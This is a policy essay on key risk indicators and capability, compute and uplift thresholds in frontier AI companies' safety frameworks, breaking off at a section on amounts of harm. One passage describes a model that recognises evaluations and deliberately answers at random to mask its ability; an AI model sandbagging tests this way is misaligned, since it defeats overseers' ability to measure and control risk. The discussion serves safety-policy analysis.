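# Key risk indicators for frontier AI: qualitative thresholds, quantitative thresholds and what makes a threshold measurable

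## What a key risk indicator is

A key risk indicator is a measurable signal that stands in for a risk. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, use these indicators to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. They cannot measure the risk directly because the harms that worry them, such as a crippling cyberattack or a biological weapon, have not happened and may never happen, so they measure how well a model does on a test of a dangerous skill. They choose a test result in advance, called a threshold, and commit to an action if a model reaches it. Each company publishes its thresholds and the actions that follow in a document called a safety framework.

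Google DeepMind tests its models against "critical capability levels", points at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One of these levels concerns cyber uplift, meaning how much a model improves an attacker's chances. Google sets an alert threshold below that level to leave time to prepare. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold that year but not the critical level, and Google responded to the test results, without waiting for an attack, by testing more often and speeding up the rollout of its safeguards.

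### Where the idea comes from

"Key risk indicator" is a term from enterprise risk management, in which a firm's board and executives monitor whatever could stop the firm from meeting its goals. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010) defines key risk indicators as metrics that give an early signal of rising exposure to risk. Management sets a level for each indicator in advance and plans what to do if the indicator reaches it. In one example, a chain of buffet restaurants monitors petrol prices and oil futures because families eat out less when petrol is expensive. When prices rise, the chain advertises cheaper options. Petrol prices are useful to the chain because they change before customer numbers do, even though they don't measure lost customers.

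Bank regulators also recommend key risk indicators. For example, a passage added in 2008 to the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Risk Management* rules suggests that banks monitor staff turnover, transaction breaks and system downtime, and link thresholds directly to these figures.

Nuclear safety has an indicator with firmer numerical thresholds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts unplanned "scrams", sudden shutdowns of a running reactor. The NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone* gives the count over the previous four quarters as a rate per 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a typical plant's year. The NRC pays increased attention to a plant if the rate exceeds 3, must respond if it exceeds 6, and considers performance unacceptable if it exceeds 25. The Callaway plant in Missouri had three unplanned scrams in 2020, and its rate exceeded 3 because the reactor ran for fewer hours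 than normal (three scrams in 6,000 hours, for example, make 3.5 per 7,000). GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reported that the NRC moved the plant into a category with extra inspections.

People who write about AI thresholds often treat nuclear power as the model of rigour. It mostly deserves this, but some thresholds in the NRC's manual are not based on risk calculations. One example is the threshold for scrams that require additional operator actions. A document on the NRC's website explains that nobody could tie this threshold to a change in the likelihood of core damage, and that it instead marks outliers from the industry norm.

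### The Seoul commitments

AI companies began including thresholds in their policies in late 2023, when Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework setting out how it would measure its models' risks and at what point severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be "deemed intolerable". According to the UK government's press release, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep a risk below that point. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

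Each signatory would define its own thresholds, with input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". Governments made a looser promise. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. The companies were quicker to publish. By December 2025 four more had joined the commitments, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published policies. That survey is by METR, a research organisation that had helped to launch the idea.

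### Indicator, threshold, tolerance, control

These policies use the same terms in different senses, so it helps to define them. The clearest definitions are in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's proposal for applying risk management methods from older industries to AI.

A key risk indicator is a measurable signal that serves as a proxy for a risk, such as a model's performance on a given set of tasks. It is a proxy because the test score itself does no harm. A threshold is the value or condition of the indicator at which a stated action is required.

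A risk tolerance is the greatest risk that a society or a developer accepts. It concerns harm in the world, not a model's behaviour in a test. Campos and colleagues prefer to express it as a probability and a severity per unit of time. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. When severity can't be quantified, a described scenario can take its place. Campos and colleagues give the example of a yearly limit of 10% on the chance that a large language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A developer that replaces an old test with a harder one has to change the indicator's threshold on the test score, but not the risk tolerance.

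A key control indicator is a measurable signal of how well a safeguard works. For a filter that blocks dangerous requests, one such indicator is the number of those requests that get past it each month. Campos and colleagues want control indicators for containment (how hard it is to steal the model), for deployment (how hard it is to misuse the model through the normal product), and for "assurance processes", which would supply positive evidence that a model with dangerous abilities will not cause harm. They note that, as of early 2025, nobody had shown an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models.

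Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. When they wrote, no AI developer had set one explicitly, but a company that releases a model behind certain safeguards has implicitly accepted whatever risk remains. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a meeting that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held at the 2025 summit in France, where some participants objected to the aviation analogy because frontier AI is new, changes constantly, has little incident data and serves no single purpose. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss thresholds. That reply answers only the objection about novelty, since a reactor does one job and its engineers can list the ways in which it fails at that job.

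### The three-way relation

The most useful idea in the framework is that the risk indicator threshold, the level of control and the risk tolerance depend on one another, so setting any two determines the third. For example, for a given tolerance and indicator threshold, there is a minimum level of control that keeps the risk within the tolerance.

Campos and colleagues put this in words, but a little notation makes it easier to see. Let *k* be the model's score on the risk indicator, *c* the level of control, and *R*(*k*, *c*) the probability per year of the harm in question. A more capable model raises *R* and better control lowers it. If *T* is the tolerance, the developer needs

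*R*(*k*, *c*) ≤ *T*,

and the minimum control at score *k* is the smallest *c* for which this holds. A higher score or a stricter tolerance demands more control. If no control that the developer can actually achieve is enough, Campos and colleagues hold that development must stop until one is.

The inequality also works in the other direction. If the safeguards will not improve soon, *c* is fixed, and the inequality gives a maximum for *k*, the most capable model the developer can have without exceeding the tolerance. Campos and colleagues think this is closer to the situation in frontier AI, where few safeguards exist against the gravest risks and capability is the main thing developers can still vary.

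They illustrate the relation with an example they label fictional. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the yearly risk of $500 million or more in economic damage below 1%. (The printed sentence has damages "below $500M", but a tolerance is meant to cap large losses, so the sensible reading is a loss of at least that size.) The parts of the example match the definitions as follows.

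| Part of the example | Role |
|---|---|
| Score on Cybench | Key risk indicator |
| 60% | Threshold on the risk indicator |
| Security level of the developer's systems | Key control indicator |
| Level 3 | Threshold on the control indicator |
| Less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage | Risk tolerance |

None of these numbers is an empirical finding. Nobody has shown that a score of 60% on Cybench, rather than 40% or 90%, is where the risk of a $500 million loss passes 1% a year, and according to a footnote to the example, such links remain hard to establish with current methods. In the notation above, nobody knows *R*. The proposed way to estimate it is a risk model, which breaks the path from capability to harm into steps and estimates each one.

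The example is also simpler than a working rule would be. Security levels describe how hard it is to steal a model, but they don't stop a criminal from opening an account and asking the model for help, so a real rule for cyber risk would also need a control threshold on misuse. The rule would also have to specify whether the 1% applies to each developer or to society as a whole. Campos and colleagues define tolerance as the aggregate risk that society accepts from AI, and they describe it as a budget that a developer divides among capabilities, with a larger share for cyber risk if the developer means to concentrate on coding. But if ten developers each ran an independent 1% chance per year, the chance of at least one such loss would be about 9.6%, so a tolerance that looks strict for one company can be lax for society.

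Campos and colleagues describe tolerance as probability times severity, but the example keeps the two numbers separate, and I think they should stay separate.

A 1% annual chance of losing $500 million and a 0.01% annual chance of losing $50 billion both give an expected loss of $5 million a year, but a society might well accept the first and refuse the second.

### Leading and lagging, inside and outside

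Beasley and colleagues distinguish key risk indicators from the performance figures that boards have always read. For a firm that sells on credit, write-offs are a lagging indicator because they record that some customers have already failed to pay. The accounts of its 25 largest customers are a leading indicator because they may show trouble before the bills fall due. To find leading indicators, Beasley and colleagues advise starting from a loss and working backwards. A breach of loan terms, for example, follows a fall in sales or a shortage of cash, which in turn follows a shift in prices or the loss of key staff. The closer an indicator is to the root cause, the more time management has to respond.

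An early warning is less reliable because any of the steps between the signal and the loss may not happen. Petrol prices can rise without restaurants losing customers, and a model that solves hacking exercises may never help a criminal.

In AI, a test score from before release is a leading indicator, and a count of real incidents is a lagging one. Campos and colleagues want developers to use both. After release, a developer can search customer request logs for incidents, which are much closer to actual harm than any test, and can set thresholds on them in case the earlier risk modelling was too optimistic. Whether an indicator is leading or lagging also depends on which harm is being considered. A scram comes after something at the plant has gone wrong, but well before an accident. Unit 2 of the Salem plant in New Jersey crossed the NRC's first threshold with a fourth unplanned scram in 2016.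 The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* treated this as a warning that came before the decline in performance had consequences for risk.

Most indicators in AI policies describe the model. Campos and colleagues add external indicators, which describe the world around it, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime or changes in the tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model take actions) that people combine with models. These matter because an unchanged model can become more dangerous if someone builds better tools around it or more criminals learn to use it, and its old score would then understate the risk. Campos and colleagues give no thresholds for external indicators, and a single developer would struggle to measure them because it sees only its own customers.

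### Four types of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sorts thresholds by what they measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four types:

- Compute thresholds apply to the computing power that went into training a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger.
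- Capability thresholds apply to what a model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.
- Risk thresholds apply to the estimated likelihood and size of the harm itself, as in aviation.
- Outcome thresholds start from a list of intolerable outcomes and ask whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario that leads to one of them.

Compute thresholds miss small models with dangerous skills and catch large harmless ones, so the Forum recommends them only as a first filter. Risk thresholds relate most directly to what people care about, but reliable risk estimates do not yet exist. Capability thresholds fall between the two, and the Forum calls them an effective compromise. Its endorsement is weak evidence because it is describing its own members' practice, but METR did find capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it surveyed.

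A model that crosses a capability threshold may still be acceptable to release. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a model first reaches an "enabling capability" threshold, such as Meta's example of "PhD level proficiency in biology", which triggers closer assessment and stronger safeguards. The developer then judges the model again, with the safeguards in place, against a threshold for acceptable deployment or further training. In the terms of Campos and colleagues, this second judgement compares the remaining risk with the tolerance. The policies in force in mid-2025 gave no number for this tolerance. OpenAI asked whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, so the tolerance depended on how each company interpreted "sufficiently" or "appropriately".

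## Thresholds written in words

Words like "sufficiently" and "appropriately" make thresholds imprecise. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all state their main capability thresholds in words. Such a threshold can still be firm if it specifies who uses the model, for what task, what the baseline is without the model, how much the model helps compared with that baseline, how reliably the user succeeds, and what harm follows.

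Here is an invented threshold that does all of this. Five criminals without specialist training break into a hospital's network in three attempts out of ten with the model's help, compared with one in ten using a search engine and no AI. Each success costs the hospital at least $10 million. Two evaluators with the same test results would probably agree on whether a model had reached this threshold. None of the four companies has written a threshold this complete, and each leaves out different parts.

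### The wording at four companies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. CB-1 concerns weapons that already exist. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The definition specifies the user and the task but not the baseline, so it is unclear whether the model's help should be compared with, for example, a library, a search engine or an older chatbot.

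The harm in CB-1 is "catastrophic damages". Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic gives examples of catastrophic risk such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". That standard is strangely high for a weapon that a few science graduates could make. Most people would call an attack that killed five thousand people catastrophic, even though it would not destabilise global systems.

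CB-2, which covers novel weapons, is the most complete of the companies' thresholds. The user is a "well-resourced team", which Anthropic describes in a footnote as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes. The model must enable this team to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, whom the team would need if it had only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The threshold has no adverb of degree. Evaluators have to judge whether the model can "functionally substitute" for a specialist, which is hard, but they know what to compare it with.

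Anthropic adopted this wording in version 3.3, in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, gives the earlier wording as help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and reports that Anthropic called the change a clarification. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". "Revised" seems more accurate, because the new wording probably sets a higher bar. A model can help a team a great deal without replacing the specialist it lacks.

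OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it in August 2026, but OpenAI still used the framework's labels that November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that GPT-6 Cyber was rated Critical and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

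*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes common thresholds across companies, reproduces both cyber definitions. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI names two ways of doing this. The model can carry out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" automatically, or it can automatically find and exploit flaws that would be useful in a real attack. A model is Critical if, with tools, it can develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a goal.

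Neither level specifies a user. This hardly matters at Critical, where the model works almost alone, but it matters at High because a professional hacker and a teenager face different bottlenecks. Neither level specifies a harm either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, comes closer when it describes cyber risk as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or increasing the impact of attacks. But that passage defines a category of risk and does not tie any action to a particular level.

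Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) ties its critical capability levels to harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the level if its help to "low to medium resourced actors" would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google judges this help, or uplift, in a set of "reference scenarios". For cyber, the model must provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to result in additional expected harm at the same scale, but Google does not specify who receives the uplift. A footnote defines the baseline for both levels as a world without generative AI.

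Google does not describe the reference scenarios in the framework or put a figure on "severe". In version 3.1 it added a lower "tracked" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which covers attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Evaluators now have to decide whether the harm a model could enable is "significant" or "severe", although Google has not defined either word.

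Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses outcome thresholds and lists "threat scenarios" that could lead to each catastrophic outcome. The framework is a second version, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced on 8 April 2026. A model is High if its release "could substantially contribute to any threat scenario". It is Critical if further development alone could do so, or if release could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

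In Meta's scenario for the outcome Cyber 1, the model helps someone break into a system with typical security for "significantly less cost and/or time" than would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", resulting in "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". Cyber 2 defines the task more exactly, as finding and exploiting flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. Meta divides its chemical and biological outcomes by the skill of the users. CB 1, for example, concerns small cells of low or moderate skill. (It is unrelated to Anthropic's CB-1.) Meta also sets numerical test scores under some of its outcomes.

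| Threshold | Who | Task | Compared with what | How much | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Make or obtain a known weapon and deploy it | Not stated | "Significantly" | "Catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced team | Design and deploy a novel weapon | The best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a rare specialist | COVID-19 scale or worse |
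| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Automate attacks, or find and exploit flaws | "Existing bottlenecks", undated | "Removes" them | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Model acts almost alone | Develop zero-day exploits, or plan and run novel attacks | Not stated | Full automation | Not stated |
| Google, weapons | Low to medium resourced actors | "Reference scenarios" | No generative AI | Not stated | "Severe scale" |
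| Google, cyber | Not stated | "High impact cyber attacks" | No generative AI | "Sufficient" | "Severe scale" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Not stated | Break into a typically secured system | No frontier AI | "Significantly less" cost or time | "Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" |
| Meta, CB 1 | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Complex laboratory work, or a deadlier version of a weak attack | Not stated in the scenario | "Substantially contribute" | "Medium-impact" weapons |

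The table has no column for reliability because none of these thresholds gives a success rate. Most of them depend on what a model "can" or "could" do, and a model that succeeds once in fifty tries can, in some sense, do the task. That 2% success rate is poor for an attacker with one chance, but an attacker who runs the model against a hundred similar targets, with independent results, has about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The success rate a threshold should specify therefore depends on how often an attacker can try, which differs between a computer network and a biology laboratory.

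### Vagueness, ambiguity and missing conditions

This wording has several different faults, though people often call all of it "vague". Fixing one fault can leave the others in place.

A vague word has no sharp boundary. If a model raises a student's chance of success from 10% to 11%, few people would say that it helped significantly. If it raises the chance from 10% to 80%, nearly everyone would. The word "significantly" doesn't specify where between the two the answer changes. A threshold that uses such a word can be made clearer with a cut-off, which will always be a little arbitrary, or with an anchor, such as a rough figure. For instance, Anthropic's footnotes to CB-2 explain that "a small number" of specialists means hundreds.

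An ambiguous phrase has more than one reading, each of which may be precise. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic set part of its threshold for automated AI research at two years of AI progress in one. After readers pointed out the ambiguity, Anthropic explained that the phrase could mean a doubled rate of progress in AI capabilities or a doubling of researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, so the two readings can give different results. Both readings use the same number, so including it did not remove the ambiguity. Anthropic chose the first reading in version 3.1.

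Google's "additional expected harm at severe scale" has the same fault, because "severe" could describe either an attack or the increase in expected harm. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1% to 1.1%. On the first reading, the model has reached the level, because the attack is certainly severe. On the second, it probably hasn't, because the additional expected harm is 0.1% of 10,000, or ten deaths a year. Defining "severe" as 1,000 deaths would not remove the ambiguity, since the attack would meet that definition and the increase in expected harm would not.

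Small changes of wording can create ambiguity too. Meta generally rates a model High if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. In the chapter on chemical and biological risks, it defines Critical partly as a model that could "meaningfully contribute" to one before full release. "Meaningfully" might be a lower bar than "substantially", or a synonym.

OpenAI's definition of Critical requires exploits "without human intervention", but *Path to Astra*, its 1 September 2026 announcement of its first Critical model, says "without a person guiding each step". A tester who restarts a stuck model twice in a week has intervened but has not guided each step, so whether the model meets the threshold would depend on which phrasing is used. OpenAI was writing a summary for general readers and may not have meant to loosen the definition.

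Defining a threshold's words more precisely does not supply a condition that is missing from it. Suppose Anthropic defined "significantly help" in CB-1 as doubling the chance of success, and a student succeeds 0.1% of the time alone, 1% with a 2023 chatbot and 1.5% with the new model. The new model multiplies the chance of success by 15 compared with working alone, which crosses the threshold, but only by 1.5 compared with using the old chatbot, which does not. The result depends on which baseline is used, and nobody has chosen one.

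Adding a missing baseline, actor or harm to a threshold is also a bigger step than clearing up an ambiguity. Anthropic could choose between two readings of its own sentence by checking what it had meant, but a company that adds a missing element has to decide which danger the threshold is for, and that decision will usually move the threshold.

### The same model under OpenAI's and Google's thresholds

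OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, while Google's cyber level depends on the harm it adds. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the same capability can therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without yet meeting Google's. They infer this from the thresholds' wording and do not name a model to which it has happened.

A model that can break into reasonably hardened networks from start to finish reaches High, but the harm it adds may be well short of Google's "severe scale", depending on what Google means by the term. To estimate that harm, Anterola and colleagues multiply the yearly number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. Suppose that without AI, criminals make 2,000 attempts a year, succeed in 5% of them and do $1 million of damage each time, for a total of $100 million. If the model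 only raises the success rate to 6%, it adds $20 million of damage a year.

A very capable model might add so little because it is expensive to run, or because criminals already break into more networks than they can make money from. Defenders might also use similar models to find and patch the flaws first. Google cites the potential for automated defence as one reason not to recommend stricter security at its cyber level. These factors don't matter under OpenAI's definition, which classes the model as High as soon as it can do the job.

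A model might also meet Google's threshold without being High under OpenAI's definition. A model that cannot carry out an attack might still coach thousands of inexperienced criminals through one, which could add severe harm and so meet Google's threshold. Whether it would also be High depends on how the word "including" in OpenAI's definition is read. Good coaching might count if automation is only one example of removing a bottleneck, but not if OpenAI meant automation to be the only way.

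Even if OpenAI defined "reasonably hardened" precisely and Google set a dollar threshold for "severe", the two companies would still be measuring different things. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless think the two levels are close enough to reconcile, since both concern large-scale attacks on defended targets. They consider agreement out of reach for OpenAI's Critical level, which has no counterpart at Google or Anthropic. Their method converts evidence of capability into expected yearly harm. This would give the companies a common quantity to debate, but the conversion needs estimates of how many attacks would occur and how often they would succeed, and Anterola and colleagues call their own values illustrative.

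### The moving baseline

A company can specify a baseline and still have a threshold that moves. "Marginal risk" is the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it, and Alaga and Chen ask what it should be compared with in *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025). The threshold stays fixed if the baseline is a fixed point, such as a world without generative AI, but if the baseline is the models already on the market, the threshold rises every time someone releases a more dangerous one.

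Let *R*₀ be the yearly risk without generative AI, *R*ₙ the risk after the *n*th model release, and Δ the largest increase that the rule permits. With a fixed baseline, every release must satisfy

*R*ₙ − *R*₀ ≤ Δ.

With a moving baseline, each release only has to satisfy

*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁ ≤ Δ,

so after *n* releases the total increase can be as large as *n*Δ. If Δ is one percentage point and ten models in a row each add 0.9 points, every one of them passes. Together they have added nine points, nine times what the fixed baseline allows.

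Two companies that offer equally dangerous models with weak safeguards can also use each other as an excuse. Each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would change little because attackers would switch to the other company's, even though the risk would fall if both withdrew their models.

OpenAI's phrase "existing bottlenecks" doesn't mention other companies, but it could still make the threshold depend on which models have already been released. Once a released model removes a bottleneck, that bottleneck no longer exists, so on a literal reading a second model with the same abilities removes nothing. Meta's "uniquely enable" has a similar problem if "uniquely" means that no other available model can do the same. Anthropic avoids this problem in CB-2 by using 2023 as the baseline.

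Google keeps the baseline in its thresholds fixed and considers other models on the market only later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google reasons that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Other considerations include how well the safeguards work and how often people have tried to misuse such models. Google may also lower its recommended security for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of less protected public models.

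The companies justify these clauses in much the same way, arguing that one developer cannot make the world safe alone. Google considers its security recommendations "of limited social utility" unless the whole field follows them, and it also weighs the harm to innovation. Anthropic calls the situation a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. In response to the problem, it separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations on its own. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's risk assessment also depends on what other developers do,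 because it uses the idea of marginal risk.

The argument has some force. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one protects few people and deprives the rest of its benefits. But the argument assumes that a second model adds little, which is not always true. The second model may be cheaper or easier to use, or it may answer requests that the first refuses. It also matters whether the first model can be withdrawn, because a company can shut off access to a model on its own servers but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

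Where a company puts the comparison with rivals also affects what it must do. When Google measures a model against a world without generative AI and considers rivals only afterwards, the model still reaches the critical level, and Google must still make a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. If the threshold included the comparison with rivals, a model no more dangerous than theirs would never reach it, and the company would not have to make a safety case.

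## Thresholds written in numbers

A company can avoid arguments over words like "significantly" by writing its threshold as a number, but how much this helps depends on what the number measures. Developers and lawmakers have used four quantities: the computing power used in training, a score on a test, how much a model changes people's success rate, and an amount of harm. Computing power is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of danger. A death toll measures the harm itself, but nobody can count it before release. Test scores and changes in success rate fall between these two, both in how easy they are to measure and in how closely they track harm.

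### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In the US, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold ten times higher, requiring developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. California's AI transparency law, SB 53, uses the same figure to define the "frontier models" it covers.

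For a standard language model, compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its compute was about

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵,

which is over the EU's threshold and under the American one. A developer chooses both quantities before training starts, so it can work out the compute before the model exists.

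The model's future capabilities have to be estimated. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out that an intolerable risk can arise without a large training run. As computing gets cheaper, more people can adapt an open model to a dangerous purpose. Raman, Madkour and colleagues also note that nobody has standardised how to measure compute. In a later article, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) describe compute thresholds as common in policy but with "significant limitations".

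In practice, compute is used to decide which developers have to assess and report on their models. These faults would matter more if compute alone were used to decide whether a company could release a model. The EU can also consider other signs of systemic risk. Raman and colleagues list several, including a model's availability to at least 10,000 business users. Business users are also easy to count, but only after release.

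### Test scores

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, adopted a test score as a trigger in 2024. If one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, Magic would add a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities to its policy before developing the model much further or releasing it. Magic treated a high score as an indirect sign of risk, because it suggested that its models were getting close to the frontier, where dangerous skills were more likely.

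A template from METR uses several benchmarks to define its "General Capability Threshold". A model stays below the threshold only if it scores below the listed figure on every benchmark, so one high score is enough to cross it. A company that follows the template also forecasts how much training compute its models would need to exceed those figures.

xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, used scores differently in a draft framework that February. Its scores were ceilings for the model with safeguards in place, and xAI would consider the safeguards adequate only if the model stayed within them. In the terms of Campos and colleagues, these are thresholds on a control indicator, whereas Magic's is a threshold on a risk indicator. xAI wrote every ceiling as "X%" and gave an example figure beside it.

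| Test | Example ceiling | Reference score in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (practical laboratory questions) | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists, 35.4% for the best models of January 2025 |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology knowledge) | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols, multiple choice) | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench (errors in laboratory protocols) | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
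| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 35% for the leading model of 2024 |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous cybersecurity knowledge) | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

Every ceiling is lower than a score that experts or existing models had already reached, so a capable new model would exceed most of the ceilings unless its safeguards lowered its scores. The easiest way to lower a score is to train the model to refuse the questions, but anyone who gets past the refusals recovers the model's full ability. A score under the ceiling therefore shows that the safeguards work against the kind of request in the test, but they may not stop a determined attacker.

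A developer can measure a model's test score before release, but still has to estimate how much harm a model with that score could cause. xAI did not explain why it set its ceiling on Cybench at 30% rather than 20% or 40%.

Even the score can mislead if a model deliberately does badly. Raman and colleagues propose a threshold for models that deceive their testers. They would treat the risk as intolerable if a model can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, unless there is strong evidence that the model is aligned. They have low confidence in this threshold because a deceptive model could recognise the test and answer at random on purpose, scoring 50% like a model that can't tell the difference.

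### Differences in success rates

An uplift study measures what a model adds to people's abilities. One group attempts a task with the model and the internet, another with the internet alone, and experts grade both groups' work. In the study of Llama 3 that Raman and colleagues describe, teams wrote fictitious plans for a biological or chemical attack. Experts graded four stages of each plan on qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success.

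Raman and colleagues propose a threshold of 25 percentage points for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If *p*₀ is an attacker's probability of success without the model and *p*₁ the probability with it, the risk is intolerable when

*p*₁ − *p*₀ ≥ 0.25

at any relevant stage of an attack. The same 25 points apply if a study grades the accuracy or completeness of a plan instead. For studies that use other measures, Raman and colleagues set the threshold halfway between a non-expert's result and an expert's, provided that the gain is at least 10 points. If non-experts score 20 and experts 80, a model that raises non-experts to 50 reaches the threshold.

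Raman and colleagues' 25-point threshold matches a "Yellow Line" that Anthropic had used in earlier testing, a 25% absolute increase in accuracy. They chose it over Anthropic's higher "Red Line", the point where a non-expert reaches expert level, to leave a margin of safety. They did not derive the figure from an estimate of deaths or attacks, and they call their numbers illustrative. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds because waiting for better data could mean waiting until after the harm has occurred.

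Measured in percentage points, a rise from 1% to 20% is smaller than a rise from 50% to 75%. That ranking is right if the number of attempts stays the same, since 100 attempts would produce 19 extra successes in the first case and 25 in the second. But the number of attempts may rise, because someone who would never try with a 1% chance of success might try with a 20% chance. A model that caused the first rise would then lead to more additional attacks than the difference suggests, even though it stays under the threshold and a model that caused the second does not.

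Gains below the threshold at separate stages can also compound. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, so the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). A model that raises each stage to 74% adds 24 percentage points per stage, one short of the 25-point threshold. The attack then succeeds about 22% of the time (0.74⁵), roughly seven times as often. That is a gain of 19 points, so the model would also stay below the threshold if the rule were applied to the whole attack.

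The result of an uplift study also has a margin of error. Raman and colleagues say a developer can compare the threshold with either the average gain or the upper end of its confidence interval, the range of gains that fit the data. Suppose 50 people work with the model and 50 without it, and their success rates are 50% and 30%. The average gain is 20 points, which is under the 25-point threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 39 points. If the interval includes the threshold, Raman and colleagues want the developer to run a larger study. With the same success rates, bringing the upper end below 25 points would take about 700 people in each group. Using the upper end is safer, but few developers could recruit that many suitable volunteers for each new model.

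A developer can therefore measure the difference before release, but only for its volunteers on the tasks it set them. It still has to estimate how closely real attackers resemble the volunteers and how many would attempt an attack.

### Amounts of harm

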